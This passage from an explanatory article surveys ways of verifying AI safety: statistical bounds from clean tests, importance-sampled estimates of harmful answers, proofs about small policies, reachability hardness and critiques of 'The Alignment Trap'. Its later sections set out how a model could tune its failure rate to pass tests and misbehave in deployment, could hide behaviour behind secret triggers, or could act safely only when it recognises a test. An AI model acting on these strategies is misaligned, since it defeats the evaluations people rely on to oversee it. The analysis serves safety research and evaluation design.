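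Let q be the probability that the model behaves acceptably each time. The chance that m tests are all clean is the average of q^m over all values of q from 0 to 1, which is 1/(m + 1). The chance that the tests and n further uses are all clean is 1/(m + n + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance of n clean uses after m clean tests, (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

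n/(m + n + 1).

After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of a failure is about 1% over 100 uses, 50% over 10,000 uses and 99.999% over a billion. To reduce the chance over a billion uses to 1%, the developer would need about 99 billion clean tests.

Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, but when a model will be used far more often than it was tested, the estimated chance of failure depends almost entirely on the developer's choice of prior. Suppose a developer gives a 50% chance to the model being perfect and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of any failure in a billion uses is then about 0.01%, whereas the uniform prior gave near certainty from the same results. The prior matters this much because the tests can rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand but cannot distinguish a rate of one in ten million from zero.

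The prospects are better if a single failure does little harm. Hubinger's numerical experiments suggest that if a disaster takes d failures rather than one, its probability is roughly the original probability raised to the power d. With two failures required, a 1% chance falls to about 0.01%, but a 99.999% chance hardly changes. Continuing to train the model while people use it may help if it lets developers correct the model after early mistakes, but it does not solve the problem, because the model can still take actions that nobody can reverse.

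Hubinger also considers a model that misbehaves on purpose but cannot tell tests from real use. It chooses its failure rate to maximise the chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use. If it behaves well with probability q each time, over m tests and n uses, that chance is q^m × (1 − q^n), which is highest when q^n = m/(m + n). The chance of at least one misbehaviour in use is then n/(m + n), almost the same as under the uniform prior. With 10,000 tests and a billion uses, the model would misbehave about once in 87 million uses, so it would pass all the tests 99.99% of the time and almost certainly misbehave later. A model that could recognise tests would do better, because it could behave perfectly until they were over.

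### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both safe and harmful answers. Angell and colleagues measured how much a test of a single answer can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, without tricks to get round refusals. Five models each gave one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next word, then 10,000 answers with normal randomness. A trained classifier judged all the answers.

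| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after one attempt but differed by 10 percentage points after 10,000. Classifier errors could explain part of the increase for every model. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the classifier's false alarms were rarer than this, at least on that model's answers.

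Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They steer the model towards harmful answers by changing its internal activity, sample from this altered version, and then correct for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of an answer x from the original model, q(x) its probability from the steered model, and h(x) equal 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of

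h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

over answers from the steered model. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the steered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 steered answers, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the correct probability. With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

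The estimate is correct on average for any steered model that can give every answer the original can, but it is unreliable if the steered model is poorly matched. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The steered model gives one of them half the time and the other once in 100,000 samples. In about 199 out of 200 experiments with 500 samples each, the rarer answer never appears and the estimate is about half the true risk. When it does appear, the estimate is about 100 times too high. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the amount of steering that should give the smallest error, and keep the steered model close to the original.

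The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. It also worked for hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and the savings were largest when the behaviour was rare. Estimates far below 10⁻⁴ have much weaker support. Even when the true probability is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the comparison left out prompts where this happened.

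### How wording changes the risk

Angell and colleagues used the estimates that need less computation to study how a prompt's wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. Another language model reworded 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would have a smaller effect, but the result shows that an estimate for one prompt may not apply to another with the same meaning.

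A developer can use risk estimates for many prompts to predict the worst risk in a larger set. If a share s of prompts have a risk above some threshold, the chance that n new prompts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated these shares from 30% of the reworded prompts and accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. Because they divided the prompts at random, rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups, so the result is good evidence about new wordings but weaker evidence about new topics.

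The method needs access to the model's weights, so testers who can only send prompts cannot use it. It also relies on the judge. The experiments covered single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, although Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the calculation to reasoning models and longer conversations.

### A lower bound without a confidence level

An importance-sampling estimate can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the true risk. For a fixed prompt, it treats the model's possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. For example, a harmful answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.0001.

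The total probability of the harmful answers found so far is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. If the bound is 0.0001 and the search finds another harmful answer with a probability of 0.00003, the bound rises to 0.00013. This bound is *sound*, meaning that it is certain to hold for the judge in use, and it has no confidence level because it does not depend on random sampling. The search uses the model's internal activity to guess which branches may lead to harm. A bad guess slows the search but cannot make the bound wrong.

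One experiment tested Llama-3.2-3B on a harmful request, with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero. The guided search proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ at one randomness setting. At a much less random setting, the bound was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Each bound therefore holds only for one prompt and one setting, and some are too small to matter in practice.

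Nazeri and colleagues obtained the upper bound in these experiments by ordinary sampling, using the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a range calculated from the exact binomial distribution. The interval splits the permitted error equally between its two ends, so when m samples contain no failures, its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.7/m instead of 3/m. For Llama-3.2-3B the upper limit was 4.9%, more than 80,000 times the lower bound.

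This is little help to a developer who wants to release a model, because proving a model safe enough requires a low upper bound on the probability of harm. The guided search could in principle provide one by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers, but a model can usually phrase a refusal in far too many ways to list. Finding no harm in some branches also gives no information about the rest. The search is more useful for showing that a model is unsafe, and it produces examples of harmful answers that developers can use in further training.

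In most of the experiments, the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of a few listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one would count as harmful. The method also assumes that an answer with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever comes next. This assumption suits dangerous instructions better than, say, a false claim that the model later corrects.

### Specifying which prompts count

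Bounds for one prompt do not show how a model behaves across the prompts it will receive. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and how a model should behave on them. A program in Lumos draws a random scenario from a graph of related items, turns it into a prompt, runs the model on it and passes the answer to a judge. It repeats this with independent scenarios and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of correct behaviour.

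In one set of tests, a driving simulator produced road scenes in clear weather and heavy rain. Two models that accept images, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered a question about every scene. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, based on 200 scenes in each case.

| Question and model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
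| Is a right turn possible? Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the car need to stop? Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

In Chaudhary and colleagues' test of right turns in rain, the road was always clear for the turn, so the correct answer was always yes, and a car that followed Qwen2-VL's wrong answer would stay where it was. They describe this failure as a critical safety risk, but it is mainly a loss of capability, much like a chatbot refusing a harmless request. Wrongly deciding not to stop is more dangerous, but the results for the stopping question combine failures to stop at a barrier with unnecessary stops on an empty road, so even a precise specification can measure something other than danger.

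An overall rate for right turns would depend on how often it rained. Lumos lets developers test each condition separately or change how often it occurs, but they still have to decide which conditions to include. The intervals describe simulated scenes, and results on real roads may differ.

Chaudhary and colleagues also sample prompts at random, then use a separate program to calculate guaranteed bounds on a model's answers to each one. This accounts for chance in both the prompt a user sends and the answer the model gives. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a language model with 4 billion parameters, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on their hostile prompts. The figure applies to that set of prompts, not to ordinary use.

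To test conversations, a Lumos program samples a path through a graph of related questions and counts the whole conversation as one test. Each answer affects what follows, so the turns are not independent. If a developer ran 200 conversations of five turns each and found no failures, the limit on the failure rate would be 1.5% per conversation, provided the conversations are independent and the judge is reliable. Counting the turns as 1,000 tests would give a limit of 0.3% per turn, but this would wrongly assume that the turns are independent.

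## Proofs about learned policies and the limits of verification

Testing a model on sampled cases and finding no failures puts an upper bound on how often it is likely to fail, but cannot establish that it never fails. A mathematical proof can establish this if the model is small enough to analyse and someone can specify exactly how its environment behaves.

### Proving a small policy safe

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) prove statements of this kind about decision trees, which are policies that choose an action by answering a series of questions, such as whether a speed is above 0.3. In one task, CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. For 200 steps, the pole must not tilt more than 12 degrees and the cart must not leave its track.

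An ordinary simulation follows one starting state at a time. VESPA follows a whole region of starting states, which it represents as a box with a lower and an upper bound for each number. At every step it does the following:

1. Cut each box wherever the tree's decision changes, so that every piece leads to a single action.
2. Calculate the range of states that each piece could reach after that action. These ranges are the boxes for the next step.
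3. Check whether any new box extends outside the safe region.

Suppose the cart's position is between 1 and 2, its velocity is between −1 and 1, and the tree pushes left whenever the position is above 1.5. Cutting the box at 1.5 gives one piece with positions from 1 to 1.5. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, that piece's next position is between 0.9 and 1.6.

The boxes contain every state the cart can reach, but they may also contain some that it cannot. So if no box leaves the safe region in 200 steps, the policy is safe over those steps from every starting state. If a box does leave it, the policy may be unsafe, or the part of the box outside the region may contain only states the cart cannot reach.

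VESPA also uses these alarms as training data. In CartPole, it traces each offending box back ten steps, to states from which the policy may still be able to recover. It then trains the policy further, starting half of the practice runs from those states, and tries the proof again.

High reward was a poor guide to safety, even though CartPole's reward counts the steps before a failure. König and colleagues selected six policies with average rewards of at least 490 out of 500. They could not verify any of them as safe for 200 steps, and for one policy the proof covered only 27 steps. Two of the six failed before step 200 in actual runs, and it is not known whether the other four are safe. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 random runs would detect the problem in only about one of every 8,300 tests.

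### What the extra safety cost

König and colleagues ran the full procedure 48 times on CartPole and 60 times on a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The requirement in the car task was to reach the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. For comparison, they repeated both experiments without starting any practice runs from the counterexamples.

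| Result | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average reward | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs ending in a full proof | 0 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

No CartPole run produced a proof covering all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, because the tree keeps cutting boxes into more boxes. If every box split in two at each step, one box would become about 1,000 after ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. VESPA slows this growth by discarding any box that lies inside another with the same action.

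The longer CartPole proofs came with a 15% drop in average reward. The median policy still scored 492, so a minority of policies accounted for most of the loss. König and colleagues suspect the loss arose because practice runs stopped at step 200, whereas the reward counts up to 500 steps. But practice runs without counterexamples also stopped at step 200, and average reward fell by only 19 points, compared with 73 when counterexamples were used. The procedure also accepted any new policy with at least as many proven steps, whatever its reward. Requiring a minimum reward might have avoided some of the loss, since a policy that balances the pole for 500 steps also satisfies the safety rule.

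The mountain-car result shows that a proof can cover a whole task, although VESPA could initially prove success from only 55.7% of the starting positions on average. The proofs apply only to the simulated physics, so a real car with a weaker engine might not reach the goal. The result does not test a trade-off between safety and capability, because the requirement and the reward both favour reaching the goal.

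### Why larger networks are hard to verify

VESPA ran out of memory on decision trees with at most 128 leaves and a state of four numbers. A language model has billions of parameters and takes prompts of thousands of tokens, and no known equations describe what its users will type next. It also lacks the simple structure of a decision tree, which divides the state space along straight lines.

Neural networks present a further difficulty in determining *reachability*, which is whether any input in a permitted range leads to a forbidden output. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers (on) and replace negative ones with zero (off). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether that pattern allows a forbidden output. But a network with only 50 units has about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

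*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this question is NP-complete. Given the right pattern, anyone can confirm a failure quickly, but no known algorithm finds a failure quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem is just as hard for networks with one layer and one output. By contrast, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that the problem reduces to a linear program if every unit passes on its input unchanged. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently.

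These results concern the worst case, so they show that some networks are very hard to verify, but others may be easy, particularly if their developers design them for verification. The results also apply to being certain that a network never fails, and do not prevent a tester from estimating how often it fails.

### The broader claims of *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The argument assumes that a safe system must never cause a catastrophe on any input, and that society will tolerate less and less error as systems become more capable. Yao illustrates the need for low error rates with a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions, or about every 11.6 days.

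Yao defends focusing on the worst case by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. That is a good reason not to rely on averages, but the theorems support less than the paper claims.

To prove that verifying a policy is hard, Yao turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a policy that acts unsafely wherever the formula is false. Proving the policy safe then means proving that the formula is always true, which is known to be at least as hard as proving that a ReLU network has no failures. Because a formula may be false for only one of its 2^m possible inputs, the proof works only when the tolerated error rate is below 2^(−m).

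Yao applies the result to a tolerance of one in a billion. At that tolerance, the proof covers formulas with at most 29 variables, whose 537 million or fewer inputs a computer could check one by one. With 100 variables, the proof applies only to tolerances below about one in 10³⁰. The theorem therefore applies to a narrower range of tolerances as policies become more complex, the reverse of what Yao's conclusion requires.

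For longer formulas, a tester can use random sampling. Meeting this tolerance at 95% confidence takes 3 billion tests without a failure, regardless of the number of variables. Running that many tests on a language model would take a great deal of compute, but the amount does not grow exponentially with the model's complexity.

### Whether safe policies have measure zero

Yao also claims that safe policies have *measure zero* among all the parameter settings of a network. This means they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of giving a safe policy. Yao concludes that training would almost never find one.

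Suppose a car's policy has one parameter w, the distance in metres at which it brakes, and the car makes a mistake on a fraction |w − 30|/100 of trips. Only w = 30 avoids every mistake, and a single point has measure zero. If the designers tolerate mistakes on 1% of trips, the acceptable values run from 29 to 31, an interval with positive measure.

The same reasoning applies to large networks. Yao's argument about tolerated errors assumes that the error rate changes continuously with the parameters. If one parameter setting has an error rate below the tolerance, all sufficiently close settings do too, and together they have positive volume. The claim therefore fails for small tolerated errors if any available policy has an error rate below the tolerance.

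Yao's proof for tolerated errors reaches the opposite conclusion because it mistakenly treats the policies that meet a loose error limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. Every policy with an error rate of at most 0.1% also meets a limit of 1%, but many policies that meet the 1% limit fail the stricter one. The paper's own simulation also contradicts the claim that the set of policies meeting the limit has measure zero. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met a limit of 1%, whereas a set with measure zero would almost certainly have contained none.

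Even the set of perfectly safe parameters need not have measure zero. If the car is safe whenever it brakes at least 30 metres from an obstacle, every larger value of w is also safe. In practice, SafeAdapt's certified boxes contain whole ranges of parameters that are provably safe in the listed states.

Another of Yao's theorems counts policies instead of measuring volume, and assumes that only one possible behaviour is safe. Safe policies are then extremely rare, but their rarity implies little about whether training can find one, because training does not choose policies at random. Training routinely finds networks that recognise handwritten digits, although these are also a tiny fraction of all possible networks.

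### Interactive proofs with an untrusted developer

Checking a model can take less data than training it if the developer supplies evidence that is easy to check. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study a client who buys a model from a developer and does not trust the developer. The client has some labelled data and can exchange messages with the developer. The guarantee has two parts:

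- If the developer is honest, the client accepts a good model with high probability.
- If the developer is dishonest, the client accepts a bad model only with small probability, however much computing power the developer has.

As in PAC learning, a model h is good if its error rate L(h) is within ε of L(H), the lowest error rate in the hypothesis class H. The client can estimate L(h) from an ordinary sample. But if the model is wrong 15% of the time, the client also needs to know whether H contains a much better one, and finding out can take almost as much data as training.

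In an invented example, a developer offers a client a filter that blocks messages whose risk score is above some cut-off. The filter is wrong 12% of the time, and the developer claims that no cut-off would do much better. As evidence, the developer tells the client that 10% of all messages are dangerous but score below 3, while another 10% are harmless but score above 7. A cut-off of 3 or more misses all those dangerous messages, and a lower cut-off blocks all those harmless ones. Every cut-off is therefore wrong at least 10% of the time, so the filter is within 2 percentage points of the best. The client only has to check the two 10% figures on a sample.

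For one class built from many cut-offs, the developer's help reduces the number of samples needed to estimate L(H) to roughly its square root, for example from a million to about a thousand, ignoring constants. For another class, the developer must be able to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the client can check the result with random samples alone. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, verification needs about as much data as learning even with the developer's help.

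The guarantee holds even if the developer is dishonest, and whatever the model's goals, as long as the client's data come from the distribution that matters and are correctly labelled. It compares the model only with others in its class, so the filter above passes even though it misses many dangerous messages or blocks many harmless ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that developers could one day use interactive proofs to show that an AI design serves human wishes before they switch it on, without stating those wishes formally. Their main protocols cover much simpler functions with yes-or-no outputs.

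### A driver's test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short set of questions that would show whether a robot shares a person's values, much as a driving test checks a driver. Their standard of success covers every state, not just the average. If V\*(s) is the best value achievable from state s by the person's standards, and V(s) is the value the robot achieves, the robot is ε-value aligned when

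V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The test should be as short as possible while keeping two error rates below chosen limits: the chance that a misaligned robot passes and the chance that an aligned one fails.

A short test can work because Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning that it always chooses the best action for some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the person knows. In one of their examples, a grid has a green goal square worth 50, white squares worth −1 and blue water squares worth −50. The tester asks the robot to choose between pairs of routes.

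Suppose one route crosses three white squares, and another crosses one white square and one blue square. If we ignore discounting, a robot prefers the first route only if 3 × white > white + blue, which simplifies to 2 × white > blue. The person's weights satisfy this, because −2 is greater than −50. A robot with weights of −1 for white and −1.5 for blue would choose the second route and fail the test. For this grid, two well-chosen questions are enough to prove that the robot's best policies are also best for the person. The same questions work for any robot that meets the assumptions, and the tester doesn't have to watch it cross the whole grid.

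In a driving task with a simulated person, one six-question test classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, a test was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can establish ε-value alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it.

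When the tester can only observe the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently in the same state next time. In that case, Brown and colleagues use approximate tests that check the robot's actions in a few informative states. When the tester can ask about the robot's preferences, the proof still depends on truthful answers. A language model might have no stable reward function, or might give the answers people want and act differently later. The interactive proof for the filter avoids this weakness because the client checks every claim against independent data.

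### Inputs that testers cannot produce

In one theorem, Yao correctly proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a policy that passes them all and causes a catastrophe on some other input. The theorem does not involve measure zero, and it does not show that training would produce such a policy.

More tests can expose ordinary failures, but not those triggered by an input that is practically impossible to find. In Christiano's example, a model behaves dangerously only when given the factors of RSA-2048. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but neither it nor the testers can calculate them.

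A secret password would have the same effect. If a model misbehaves only after a random 128-bit password, a billion random guesses have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding it. An average-case guarantee of a near-zero failure rate can therefore be correct even though someone who knows the password can cause the failure at will.

Yao tries to prove that such hidden triggers make verification intractable, but the policy in the proof misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it. A rare trigger is much harder to find. A proof that covered every possible input would rule it out, as VESPA's successful proofs do for starting positions in the mountain-car task. Given the reachability results, developers cannot expect such a proof for every large network.

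### Models that recognise a test

A model may also fail on inputs that testers could easily produce, but only when it classifies them as real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations and never when it detects a test. If it mistakes 1% of tests for real use, the measured failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The failure rate in real use is 100 times higher, and running more tests of this kind would not close the gap.

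*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use about 89% of the time. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

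The scores depend partly on which records were used. All the models judged conversations involving Claude models to be more like real use than those involving other companies' models, so they may have been partly detecting writing style. The records of real use also came from public sources, which may differ from a company's own traffic.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, provided the models answered honestly. They did not measure whether recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on that question. It cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise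 the evaluation.

Testers with access to a model's internals may be able to suppress its recognition of tests. In another study cited there, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked because they had trained the difference in behaviour themselves. A tester with an unfamiliar model would not know in advance how it behaves when it does not recognise a test.
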